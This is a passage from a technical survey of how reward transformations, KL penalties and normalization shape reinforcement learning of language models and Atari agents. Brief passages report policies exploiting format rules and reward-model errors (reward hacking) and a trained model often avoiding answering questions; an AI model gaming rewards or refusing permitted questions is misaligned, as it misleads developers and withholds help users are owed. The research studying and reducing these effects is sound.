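For GRPO, the calculation is simplest when the group is so large that its mean is p and its standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). A correct answer then gets the weight (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)) and a wrong one gets −p/√(p(1 − p)). The difference is

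w(p) = 1/√(p(1 − p)),

which is the slope of 2 arcsin(√p). *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) contains a proof of the same result.

The table gives the weight w(p) for a hard prompt, a middling one and an easy one.

| Algorithm | Objective h(p) | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling, very large groups | log p | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
| Rejection sampling, 16 responses | roughly log p | 14.9 | 2.0 | 1.01 |
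| GRPO, very large groups | 2 arcsin(√p) | 10.05 | 2 | 10.05 |
| GRPO, 16 responses | roughly 2 arcsin(√p) | 3.73 | 1.93 | 3.73 |

Engineers can also use the derivation in reverse. To target a smooth h, they set b_s − a_s to the slope of h at s/(G − 1), and the match improves as G grows. Dividing by the variance instead of the standard deviation makes h roughly the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is another increasing h. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues, 2026) showed that picking prompts by their success rate also changes h, because it multiplies w(p) by the chance of being picked.

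### Small groups and the constant ε

The arcsine formula's weights grow without limit as p approaches 0, but a finite group's weights are bounded. With 16 responses, w(p) never exceeds √15 (about 3.87), the advantage of a lone correct answer. With two responses, GRPO gives +1 and −1 to a mixed pair and 0 to a matching pair. The difference b_s − a_s is 1 whether the other response is right or wrong, so GRPO with groups of two has the same objective as REINFORCE, h(p) = p. Okonkwo and colleagues derived the correction to the arcsine formula for every group size and proved that, for any p strictly between 0 and 1, it shrinks toward 0 as groups grow.

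Implementations of GRPO also add a small constant ε to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero when all the rewards are equal. The standard deviation of 0/1 rewards is at most 0.5, so if ε is much larger than that, the denominator hardly varies and h is again close to a multiple of p. The constant also makes GRPO slightly sensitive to the scale of the rewards, since shrinking the gap between the two rewards makes ε larger relative to the standard deviation.

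### Why the choice of h might not matter

With one prompt, a policy that maximizes p also maximizes every increasing function h(p). With many prompts, the same holds if the model can reach p = 1 on all of them, because every increasing h is largest at p = 1. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any h to p itself.

People who hold this view compare the choice between GRPO and REINFORCE to the choice between log loss and hinge loss for training a classifier. Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, so it keeps falling as the classifier becomes more confident in that class. Hinge loss falls to zero once an example is on the correct side of the boundary by a set margin. When a boundary can separate the classes perfectly, both losses lead to one that does. With enough data, the two losses give comparable classifiers, and which works better depends on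 the task.

Davis and Recht also expect the best h to vary between tasks, and they acknowledge that it may affect the course of training. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) likewise distinguishes the endpoint of training from its course. GRPO and Dr. GRPO, a variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, have the same endpoint, where the model solves every prompt, but they weight prompts differently during training.

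### When the KL penalty is weak

Under a KL penalty, the spacing of scores affects the best policy, but it matters less as β falls. In the earlier example with β = 1, the sigmoid scores make A only 1.12 times as probable as B. At β = 0.01, they make A more than 100,000 times as probable, so the policy answers A almost every time, as it does with the raw scores.

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, proved a more general result for rewards based on rank. They replace a response's score with its quantile t, the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher, and then apply an increasing function f. The best policy weights each response by e^(f(t)/β). When β is small, only responses with t close to 1 keep much weight, and any smooth f is nearly linear over that short range. Two functions with the same slope at t = 1 therefore lead to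 almost the same policy, and the KL divergence between the two policies shrinks at least in proportion to β. If the slopes differ, rescaling β for one of the functions compensates for the difference.

The functions f(t) = t and f(t) = log t both have slope 1 at t = 1. At β = 1, the average quantile of the best policy's responses is 0.58 for f(t) = t and 0.67 for the logarithm. At β = 0.1 the averages are 0.900 and 0.917, and at β = 0.01 both are 0.990. The logarithm gives exactly the best-of-n distribution with n = 1/β + 1, so at β = 0.1 it matches picking the best of 11 responses.

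Matrenok and colleagues observe that large training pipelines use a β of about 0.1, where these two policies are already close. But the theorem requires continuous rewards and a function f that has a finite value and a non-zero slope at t = 1. This excludes 0/1 rewards and raw scores with no upper bound, because such scores rise without limit as t approaches 1. In their preliminary experiments, log t did slightly worse than t. They point out that training rarely reaches the best policy, so transformations with the same best policy can still give different results.

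### Where the premises fail

The argument assumes a model with enough capacity, training that runs to the end, at most a very weak lasting KL penalty, and a reward worth maximizing fully.

Capacity matters because a model that can't solve every prompt has to do worse on some to do better on others. Suppose a model can't tell two kinds of prompt apart, and answer A is right for 70 percent of them and answer B for the other 30 percent. Maximizing the average success rate p means always answering A, which succeeds 70 percent of the time. The arcsine objective has the same optimum here. Maximizing the average of log p means answering A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent. That lowers average success to 58 percent, but the model still succeeds on the rarer kind of prompt 30 percent of the time. Real runs also leave some prompts unsolved. In experiments reported in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement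 Learning* (2026), training with REINFORCE-style or GRPO weights pushed success rates towards 0 on some prompts and 1 on others, while a log-like objective kept them spread out.

Few training runs continue until nothing is left to learn, and h affects which prompts improve first. Runs stopped early can therefore produce different policies under h(p) = p, the arcsine, and the logarithm. Consider a simple model in which each prompt has its own parameter, the log-odds of a correct answer, and training follows the average update. With h(p) = p, raising a hard prompt's success rate from 1 to 50 percent takes about 8 times as long as raising an easier prompt's from 50 to 90 percent. It takes 3.7 times as long with the arcsine and roughly half as long with the logarithm.

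Sampling makes this worse because, at a success rate of 0.1 percent, a group of 16 contains no correct answer 98 percent of the time, and the update is then zero for both rejection sampling and GRPO. Davis and Recht stress that no choice of h helps if the model never succeeds. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, analysed training with a limited number of steps and found no h that is best in general. The best choice depends on the evaluation metric, how strongly each prompt responds to an update, and how noisy the updates are.

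A lasting KL penalty changes the endpoint itself. If the policy can take any probabilities, training settles where a further rise in h(p) no longer pays for the extra penalty:

log-odds(p) = log-odds(p_ref) + h′(p)/β,

where p_ref is the reference model's success rate and h′ is the slope of h. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derived this balance for GRPO and proved that the resulting success rate is higher than the reference model's. With p_ref = 0.1 and β = 1, the success rate settles at 23 percent for h(p) = p, 45 percent for the arcsine and 48 percent for the logarithm. At β = 0.1 it exceeds 99.9 percent for all three.

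Developers who train on 0/1 rewards often drop the KL penalty. Okonkwo and colleagues did so in their experiments on mathematics problems, and *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) does the same. The premise about the KL penalty therefore often holds for this kind of training, but the premises about capacity and training time are more likely to fail.

Whether a policy should fully maximize a reward depends on what the reward measures. A correct answer to a mathematics problem is worth getting every time. Rewards for following rules about the form of a response are less safe to maximize, even when a program can check the rules. Mroueh cites evidence from *Tulu 3* that policies exploited such rules when the KL penalty was weak. A reward model only estimates what people prefer, so the response it scores highest may exploit its errors, and that response will still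 score highest after any strictly increasing transformation.

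## The view that the size of the reward is part of the goal

Few policies give the highest-scoring response every time. Most do better on some prompts than on others and produce a range of responses to each one, so which of two policies is better depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Researchers who start from this fact treat those gaps as part of the goal, and they regard a raw reward and its squashed version as defining different tasks.

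### Choices between gambles

This view rests on expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. The theory gives each outcome a number, called its utility, and ranks gambles by their average utility. Reinforcement learning does the same with rewards.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern started from preferences instead of numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists their four assumptions. A person can compare any two gambles, and the comparisons are transitive. For any three gambles, some mixture of the best and the worst is as good as the middle one. Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, at the same odds, doesn't change which is better. Anyone with such preferences ranks gambles by the average of some utility function, and only the zero and the unit of that function are arbitrary. Converting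 Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the same two things, by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32.

Suppose one option always leads to an outcome worth 2, while another leads to 6 with a probability of 40 percent and to 0 otherwise. The gamble is better because it averages 2.4. Transforming each reward r into σ(r − 2) makes the outcomes 0, 2 and 6 worth 0.12, 0.50 and 0.98, which preserves their order. But the gamble now averages 0.46, so the sure option, at 0.50, is better.

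The gamble is worth taking when the probability of getting the 6 exceeds (2 − 0)/(6 − 0), or one third. A positive affine transformation multiplies both differences by the same number, so the ratio stays the same. The sigmoid raises it to 0.38/0.86, or 44 percent, so a 40 percent chance of the 6 is no longer enough. An agent becomes risk-averse under a function that flattens as the reward grows and risk-seeking under one that steepens.

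### Where a language model meets gambles

Developers choose one set of weights for all prompts, so they face gambles even when each finished response gets a fixed score. Suppose a model's responses all score 2, and a change to its weights would raise the score to 6 on 40 percent of prompts and lower it to 0 on the rest. For the next prompt, making the change is the same gamble as trading a certain 2 for a 40 percent chance of 6 and a 60 percent chance of 0. The change raises the average raw reward but lowers the average sigmoid reward. A ranking of the responses to each prompt isn't enough to decide which average to use.

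Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, turned this into an impossibility theorem. If the data record only which of two responses is better, no algorithm can always select the model the developer prefers. Their proof uses two models that differ on two prompts, with each model better on one prompt. Two developers can agree on every comparison of responses and still prefer different models, because they care about the prompts to different degrees. The developers' data are identical, so any algorithm gives both the same model, and one developer gets the model they like less.

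Whitfill and Slocum also proved that two rewards rank all possible models alike exactly when

r′(x, y) = a r(x, y) + b(x), with a > 0.

The shift b can vary between prompts because the model doesn't choose its prompts. The scale a has to be the same for all of them, because tripling the rewards on only one prompt would make any improvement there count three times as much against losses on other prompts.

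To check whether training makes such trade-offs in practice, they tracked the loss on 100 validation examples during a run of DPO (direct preference optimization), which trains a policy on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The average loss fell, but 27 percent of the prompts ended with a higher loss than they started with. Training therefore didn't reduce the loss on every prompt, though a higher loss doesn't prove that the model's answer to that prompt got worse.

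### What the gaps in a learned reward measure

If the gaps between rewards matter, using the raw reward needs as much justification as transforming it. A reward model's gaps measure how reliably judges prefer one response to another, which Whitfill and Slocum argue is a poor measure of importance. Nearly every judge prefers a response without an obvious spelling error to the same response with one, and accurate health information to dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry model therefore gives both improvements about the same gap.

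They therefore asked five people, for more than 25,000 pairs of responses, how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. The payments were hypothetical. They then trained models to match the stated amounts. In one test, the labelers also compared two models that differed on only three prompts and said which they preferred overall. Training on the amounts picked a model that the labeler liked at least as much as the other in 90 percent of 401 cases, against 83 percent for DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 92 percent for training on the amounts and 33 percent for DPO.

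In ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, training on the stated amounts and DPO produced the preferred response about equally often, at 51 to 52 percent. When Whitfill and Slocum weighted each case by its stated amount, training on the amounts reached 57 percent and DPO 53 percent. DPO did better on differences of style, by 67 to 56 percent. The data on amounts therefore changed which comparisons the model got right more than how many, as one would expect if larger gaps give a comparison higher priority.

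### The best policy under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, the gaps matter even for a single prompt. The policy has to choose probabilities π(y) that add up to 1 and maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) contains a short derivation of the e^(r/β) weighting used in earlier examples. It introduces a Lagrange multiplier λ, a number that enforces the constraint on the sum, and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

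r(y) − β( log( π(y) / π_ref(y) ) + 1 ) + λ = 0.

Since β and λ are the same for every response, log π(y) must equal log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β plus a constant. Taking exponentials gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret this as updating a belief: the reference model is the prior, and the reward is the evidence.

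Z cancels when one compares two responses:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = ( π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) ) × e^((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

When training maximizes reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, the ratio of the best policy's probabilities for two responses depends on their rewards only through the gap between them. Adding any function of the prompt to the reward therefore leaves the best policy unchanged. If β and the reference model stay fixed, no other change to the rewards of responses the reference model can produce has this property, because two rewards with the same best policy must have the same gap between every pair of those responses. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant preserves all preferences between gambles, but it is equivalent to dividing β by that constant, so it changes the best policy when β is fixed.

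The exponential makes the policy very sensitive to the scale of the reward. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that at β = 0.001, which they describe as a common setting, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the probability ratio of two responses by e¹⁰⁰, or more than 10⁴³. But if the rewards are equal, the ratio stays at its reference value for every β. When all correct answers earn 1, a correct answer that is 15 times as probable as another under the reference model is still 15 times as probable under the best policy.

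### Separating scale from curvature

Suppose three answers score 0, 2 and 6, and the reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The table shows the best policy for the raw reward and for the sigmoid.

| Reward used in training | β | Answer scoring 0 | Answer scoring 2 | Answer scoring 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | – | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| r | 1 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.92 |
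| σ(r − 2) | 1 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| σ(r − 2) | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.73 |

At β = 1, the sigmoid lowers the probability of the top answer from 0.92 to 0.18. Most of this drop comes from scale, since the sigmoid shrinks the range of rewards from 6 to 0.86. Setting β to 0.19 makes the gap between the first two answers count as much as it did before and raises the top answer's probability to 0.73. The remaining difference comes from the sigmoid's curvature, which reduces the ratio of the upper gap to the lower gap from 2 to 1.27, and no value of β can restore the original ratio.

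An experiment that compares raw and squashed rewards at the same β therefore mixes two effects. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* deals with this by using smaller penalties for the transformed reward, so that both policies end up about equally far from the reference model.

The formula also assumes that the model can represent the best policy. With rewards of 0 and 1, a larger scale should only remove wrong answers and leave the correct ones in their reference proportions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested this with bigram models, which choose each token based only on the one before it and are too simple to reach that target. At β = 0.02, an average of 99.6 percent of outputs were valid across eight base models, but their variety collapsed. The total variation distance between the policies and the target, which is 0 for identical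 distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap, averaged 0.70, even though the same family of models contained policies that averaged 0.36. So for a limited model, a larger reward scale can improve the score while moving the policy away from the distribution that the objective describes.

### Deriving a transformation from a goal

Because the formula links each reward to a best policy, a developer can choose the policy first and work backwards to the reward. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* derives the log-sigmoid in this way. Its aim is a model that samples from the reference model's good responses. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a response, given that it is good, is proportional to

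π_ref(y | x) × P(good | x, y).

Developers can strengthen or weaken the second factor by raising it to the power 1/β. The result matches the formula for the best policy under the training reward log P(good | x, y).

The derivation then needs a definition of "good". The paper counts a response as good if a judge would prefer it to a chosen reference response to the same prompt. If that response scores r_ref, the Bradley–Terry model gives this a probability of σ(r − r_ref), so the training reward is

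u(x, y) = log σ( r(x, y) − r_ref(x) ).

At β = 1, the target is the distribution you get by sampling responses from the reference model and keeping only those that a judge prefers to the reference response. With r_ref = 2, the three answers in the example get probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27.

Training on the raw reward instead multiplies each reference probability by the odds of winning, P/(1 − P), which have no upper limit. Suppose one response beats the reference response 99 percent of the time and another beats it 99.9 percent of the time. Their odds are 99 and 999, so the raw reward favours the second by a factor of about 10, while the log-sigmoid favours it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01.

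The paper gives two reasons to prefer the smaller factor. First, if the reference response is already good, a person would see little difference between the two responses. Second, a learned reward model is unlikely to tell them apart reliably. A perfect reward model would remove the second reason but not the first, which concerns what the developer values. The paper's PPO experiments are mainly relevant to the second reason, because they test whether the transformation reduces reward hacking.

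### Why the scores need centering

Human comparisons don't determine where zero lies on the reward scale for each prompt. The position of that zero doesn't affect KL-penalized training on raw scores, but it does affect training on a curved function of them. Suppose a second reward model fits the same comparisons but scores the three answers 10, 12 and 16. The log-sigmoid of each score is almost 0, so the policy stays at the reference model and gives the top answer with a probability of 0.10. If a third reward model scores them −10, −8 and −4, the log-sigmoid is almost a straight line over that range, and the policy gives the top answer with a probability of 0.92.

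Subtracting r_ref removes this arbitrariness. In an ablation on helpfulness, centering alone did not change the results, as the formula predicts. The log-sigmoid without centering did worse than the raw reward.

The reference score also determines where the reward flattens. If it is too low, improvements add little reward while the responses are still poor, and if it is too high, the function is nearly linear and has little effect. For helpfulness, the paper uses an estimate of the 85th percentile of the initial model's scores on each prompt. For harmlessness, it uses the scores of stock refusals such as "I can't answer that". The derivation determines the shape of the transformation, but the developer chooses the reference score.

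### Combining several rewards

Developers often want a response to have more than one property, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Adding the raw scores lets a high score on one property make up for a low score on the other. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* compares a response that beats the reference 90 percent of the time on each property with one that beats it 45 percent of the time on the first and 99 percent on the second. Adding the raw scores is equivalent to multiplying the odds of beating the reference, which gives 9 × 9 = 81 for the first response and 0.82 × 99 ≈ 81 for the second, so the sum treats the two responses as equal.

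Adding log-sigmoids multiplies probabilities instead, because a sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. The products are 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 for the second, a ratio of about 1.8. If the judgements on the two properties are independent for a given prompt and response, the product is the probability that the response is good on both, so the sum acts as a logical AND.

Independence is a strong assumption, but this example doesn't depend on it. Whatever the correlation between the tests, the probability of passing both is between 0.80 and 0.90 for the first response and between 0.44 and 0.45 for the second.

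Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, took the shape of their transformation from economics. Under the Inada conditions, extra bread is worth an enormous amount to a starving person and almost nothing to someone with plenty. Their function has a threshold τ for an acceptable score, a slope b below it and a curve above it. In the version they chose, a score r becomes

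b(r − τ) if r ≤ τ, and log(r − τ + 1) if r > τ.

They set b = 2 and τ = 0 after a search on validation data. Suppose one response scores 4 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, and another scores 0.5 on both. Both raw sums are 1. Transforming only the harmlessness scores changes the sums to −2 for the first response and 0.91 for the second.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, with this sum and compared it with the same model trained on the raw sum. A larger Gemma model judged the results and, excluding ties, preferred the transformed version in 75 percent of comparisons on harmlessness and 52 percent on helpfulness. Straightening the curve above the threshold made little difference. Lowering b to 1 severely reduced helpfulness because the model often avoided answering. The shape of the function doesn't easily explain this, since a weaker penalty for harm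 should give a model less reason to avoid questions. The experiment supports transforming the scores before adding them, but it is weaker evidence for the economic account of why this works.

### Other goals, other transformations

A developer who wants varied responses needs different gaps between rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues looked for a reward whose best policy gives equal probability to every response above a quality threshold. The ratio formula shows that the rarer of two such responses under the reference model needs a reward that is higher by β times the logarithm of the ratio of their reference probabilities. Their method takes the good response that the reference model gives most often, keeps its reward, and uses this rule to set the rewards of the other good responses.

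With a threshold of 2 and β = 1, the answer that scored 6 gets a reward of 2 + log(0.4/0.1) = 3.39. The two good answers then each have a probability of 0.46. If the answer scoring 2 had been rarer, it would have received the higher reward, so this transformation doesn't always preserve the order of the original rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues found that the transformation improved both quality and diversity in language models and in models that generate molecules.

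The right reward gaps also depend on how people will use the trained model. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) studied models that are used with a further procedure after training, such as best-of-n sampling. They measured success by how often the procedure's output from the trained model beats its output from the reference model. They proved that, for any such procedure, ordinary KL-penalized training on some transformed reward gives the best policy. The transformed reward of a response is the rate at which the success measure rises with that response's probability.

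If the model's responses are used as sampled, the function is the response's quantile among the reference model's responses. Best-of-n sampling requires a different function, and so does defending against an attacker who samples n responses and uses the most harmful one. Balashankar and colleagues designed transformations for these two cases and improved win rates by 3 to 8 percent over existing methods.

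### Changing the penalty instead of the reward

Engineers can also change the effective gaps without touching the reward. The usual KL penalty, known as reverse KL, averages log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own responses. Forward KL averages log(π_ref/π) over the reference model's responses. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, derived the best policy under the forward penalty:

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

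where Λ is a number above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to 1. They then solved for the reward that would give the same policy under reverse KL:

r̃ = −β log(Λ − r) + constant.

This function increases with r and gets steeper as r approaches Λ, so it is convex. Switching from reverse to forward KL therefore has the same effect on the best policy as stretching the top of the reward scale relative to the bottom. The opposite switch corresponds to a concave transformation, which compresses high rewards.

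For the three answers at β = 1, Λ is about 6.12, and the best policy under forward KL gives them probabilities of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.82. The gap between the two weaker answers shrinks from 2 in the raw reward to 0.40 in the equivalent reward, while the top answer's lead over the second shrinks only from 4 to 3.52.

No single function works for all prompts, because Λ depends on each prompt's rewards and reference probabilities. Whether the function is convex or concave also depends on the penalty. Replacing KL with the Pearson chi-squared divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ, corresponds to a concave transformation.

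This matters for GRPO because Zhang and Ba show that its KL term has the gradient of the forward penalty, even though the term correctly estimates the reverse penalty on average. GRPO's penalty does not exactly match a transformed reward, because GRPO applies it token by token and the theorem concerns whole responses.

In the paper's experiments, a 3-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions with a search engine averaged 42.3 percent correct with a forward-KL penalty and 36.4 percent with a reverse-KL penalty. Adding a term that moves probability towards less likely tokens raised the reverse-KL result to 42.5 percent. The difference between the two penalties may therefore have come mainly from how much randomness each left in the policy.

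## The view that transformations matter mainly for stable training

Many engineers rescale rewards to make training run smoothly, because neural networks learn poorly from numbers that are very large, very small or constantly changing in size. They treat the policy's goal as unchanged by the rescaling.

### How reward scale reaches the critic

Reward scale matters most to the critic, because the critic has to predict the actual size of the return. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, worked out how a squared-error loss responds to scale. Write the prediction as V = w·h, where h is the output of the network's lower layers and w holds the weights of the last layer. Half the squared error then has the gradient

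(V − R) h for the last layer, and (V − R) w ∇h for the lower layers.

If all returns become 100 times as large, so do the errors and, after some training, the last layer's weights, w. The last layer's updates are then 100 times as large, which is appropriate because its weights need to grow by the same factor. The lower layers' updates are 10,000 times as large, although those layers don't need to change to fit the larger returns.

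Suppose a critic has only two weights and predicts V = w × u. The return is 1, w is 1 and u is 0.9. With a step size of 0.1, the update moves u by 0.1 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.01, towards the right value. If the return and w are both multiplied by 100, the prediction is 90, the error is 10, and the same step size moves u by 0.1 × 10 × 100 = 100. If w stays at 100, the next prediction is 10,090.

The critic's errors then affect the advantages. In the earlier three-token example, the final score was 1 and the critic predicted 0.5, 0.7 and 0.4. Suppose the scores double. A critic that had adapted would predict 1.0, 1.4 and 0.8, and at λ = 0 the advantages would be 0.4, −0.6 and 1.2. A critic that still makes the old predictions gives 0.2, −0.3 and 1.6, so the last token gets too much credit. At λ = 1 the outdated predictions only add noise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists this among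 the main problems of PPO on language models: wrong values produce wrong advantages, which produce a wrong gradient direction.

PPO implementations commonly standardize the advantages over a batch before updating the policy. This removes a constant scale from the policy update, but it can't correct the proportions between tokens' advantages, and it doesn't change the critic's loss.

### What Adam corrects

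Most developers train with Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's average recent gradient by the square root of a running average of its squared gradient. Multiplying every gradient by 100 also multiplies the divisor by 100, so the factor cancels. *Return-based Scaling* (2021), a study of normalization in Atari agents, found that Adam seemed to neutralize many of the differences in scale. A similar agent trained with plain gradient descent played about as badly as a random agent at every learning rate tried.

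The cancellation works only if the scale stays constant, because the divisor reflects past gradients. With common settings, it averages over roughly the last 1,000 updates. If the gradients suddenly grow 100-fold, Adam's steps grow to about 6.6 times their usual size within a dozen updates. If the gradients shrink 100-fold, the steps fall to about 1 percent of their usual size and take thousands of updates to recover. Such changes are normal in reinforcement learning because returns grow as the policy improves.

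Adam also needs more steps to train the critic when returns are larger. To predict 1,000 instead of 1 from the same features, the last layer needs weights 1,000 times as large, but each Adam step still changes each weight by only about the learning rate.

### Clipping the scores of Atari games

Engineers met these problems on a large scale when they tried to train one algorithm on many Atari games. *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (Sullivan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports that the highest possible scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural-network version of Q-learning, and replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. The paper did this to limit the size of the error gradients and to make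 one learning rate usable across games, and it acknowledged that the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones. A 2015 version of DQN clipped rewards to between −1 and 1, which has the same effect when scores are whole numbers.

*Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the resulting ties with a one-throw bowling game, where clipping makes knocking down one pin as good as knocking down all ten. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that over a longer game, an agent trained on clipped rewards maximizes how often it scores instead of how much.

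Dividing each game's rewards by a constant would avoid the ties, but an engineer has to know the right constant before training. *First return, then explore* (2020) could work it out because its agent first explored each game with a method that reward scale doesn't affect. The paper then multiplied all of a game's rewards by one number, chosen to give every game about the same average value.

### PopArt

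Van Hasselt and colleagues wanted to normalize without knowing the scale in advance and without changing the reward. Their method, PopArt, tracks a running mean m and standard deviation s of the critic's targets. The network learns the standardized targets, and the algorithm converts its output back:

V(x) = s (w·h(x) + b) + m.

Updating m and s on their own would change the prediction for every state. Suppose s = 2, m = 10, w·h = 0.5 and b = 0.5, so the prediction is 12. If a few large returns raise s to 4 and m to 20, the prediction jumps to 24, although nothing has shown that 12 was wrong for this state. PopArt therefore changes the last layer at the same moment:

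w′ = (s/s′) w and b′ = (s b + m − m′)/s′.

In the example, w·h becomes 0.25 and b becomes −2.25, so the prediction is still 4 × (−2) + 20 = 12. The standardized targets are also bounded. If each new target has a weight of 0.0001 in the running averages, no standardized target can exceed 100 in size, however large the raw return.

Van Hasselt and colleagues trained a DQN variant on 57 games with clipped rewards, with raw rewards, and with raw rewards plus PopArt. They measured the typical gradient size in each game. With raw rewards, this size varied between games by more than six orders of magnitude, so no single step size suited them all. Clipping reduced the range to almost four orders of magnitude, and PopArt reduced it to less than two.

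Clipping had made training stable but had also given the agents a different goal, so removing it changed how they played. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the clipped agent valued ghosts no more than pellets, while the PopArt agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. In *Time Pilot*, the PopArt agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly for its many points, while the clipped agent shot at anything that moved. The clipped agent's safer strategy scored more in the long run, partly because both agents discounted rewards more than a dozen or so seconds away. PopArt did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the 57 games. The median difference in score was only 0.4 percent, but scores on many games changed dramatically.

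*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) extended the method to agents with a separate policy and critic, and normalized the policy's updates as well.

### Compressing values instead of rewards

Pohlen and colleagues also kept the raw reward, but they compressed the values with a curved function:

h(z) = sign(z) (√(|z| + 1) − 1) + 0.01z.

This turns 1 into 0.42 and 10,000 into 199. Their reason was that targets with a high variance can make training diverge. The network learns Q(s, a) on the compressed scale. To compute a target, the algorithm undoes the compression, adds the reward and compresses the sum again:

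target = h( r + γ h⁻¹( max Q(s′, a′) ) ).

Because h applies to the whole remaining return, it avoids the reversals caused by taking the square root of each reward separately. If each action has only one possible result, the correct solution is h applied to the true optimal values, and the best action stays the same because h is increasing. In the formula, h⁻¹ recovers the true value of the next state, r + γ times that value gives the true value of the action, and h compresses it.

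The proof fails when results depend on chance, because the network then learns an average of compressed values. Suppose one action leads to 100 or 0 with equal probability, while another always leads to 40. The gamble averages 50, but on the compressed scale it averages 5.02 and the sure option is worth 5.80, so the agent chooses the sure option. Converting 5.02 back to the original scale gives about 32 instead of 50.

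For environments with random outcomes, Pohlen and colleagues proved only that learning converges, possibly to the wrong solution, if γ is small enough. With their function, the limit is about 0.02, but they trained with γ = 0.999. Atari games suit the method better than this limit suggests because the console is deterministic by design, as *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) notes. Pohlen and colleagues' agent, which also used human demonstrations, beat an average human on 40 of 42 games. In tests on six games, removing the compression left training stable but made the results much worse.

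Text generation is deterministic too, as Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) note in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*. But the guarantee doesn't carry over to PPO's critic, because the critic predicts the average return of a policy that picks its tokens at random. If half of the policy's continuations earn 100 and half earn 0, a critic trained on compressed returns would predict 32 instead of the true average of 50.

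### Measurements of reward scale

Sullivan and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that raw rewards harm training through the critic. They trained PPO on the 57 Atari games and added techniques from DreamerV3, another reinforcement learning system, one at a time. One of these compresses only the critic's targets, using sign(z) ln(|z| + 1), and leaves the reward unchanged. Without reward clipping, it improved scores dramatically, and all the techniques together recovered most of what PPO lost without clipping. The compression made results slightly worse where scale was not a problem, as with clipped rewards or on 35 simulated control tasks whose returns already lay between 0 and 1,000.

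In *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, Luo (2026) varied the reward scale. With rewards multiplied by 1,000, a simple actor-critic agent scored 0.002 without PopArt and 0.996 with it, where 0 is random play and 1 is perfect. With rewards multiplied by 0.001, both versions scored close to 0, so PopArt helped only with the large rewards.

Luo also tested Disco103, an update rule that a search program discovered. It carries a memory from one update to the next. On Catch, a simple game, Disco103 scored at least 0.8 at every scale from 0.001 to 1,000. When Luo reset the memory after every update, Disco103 reached that score only at scales from 1 to 1,000. Like the Atari agent *Agent57* (2020), Disco103 also compresses its value targets with almost the same square-root function that Pohlen and colleagues used.

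Nobody seems to have published a comparable sweep for PPO on language models that multiplies the reward by a range of constants and holds everything else fixed.

### Normalizing the scores of reward models

Early work on language models dealt with a different problem, which is that the scale of a reward model can change whenever developers retrain it. Ziegler and colleagues retrained theirs up to 19 times during a run, each time with a new random final layer. They said they standardized its scores to keep the scale consistent across training.

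Later teams at OpenAI only shifted the scores. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) set the average score of the human reference summaries to 0 and gave no reason. The InstructGPT team made a similar shift and explained in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that shifts don't change the reward model's loss. The shift doesn't change the best policy either, but it does change the critic's first errors. Both teams also started the critic as a copy of the reward model, so its first predictions were on roughly the right scale.

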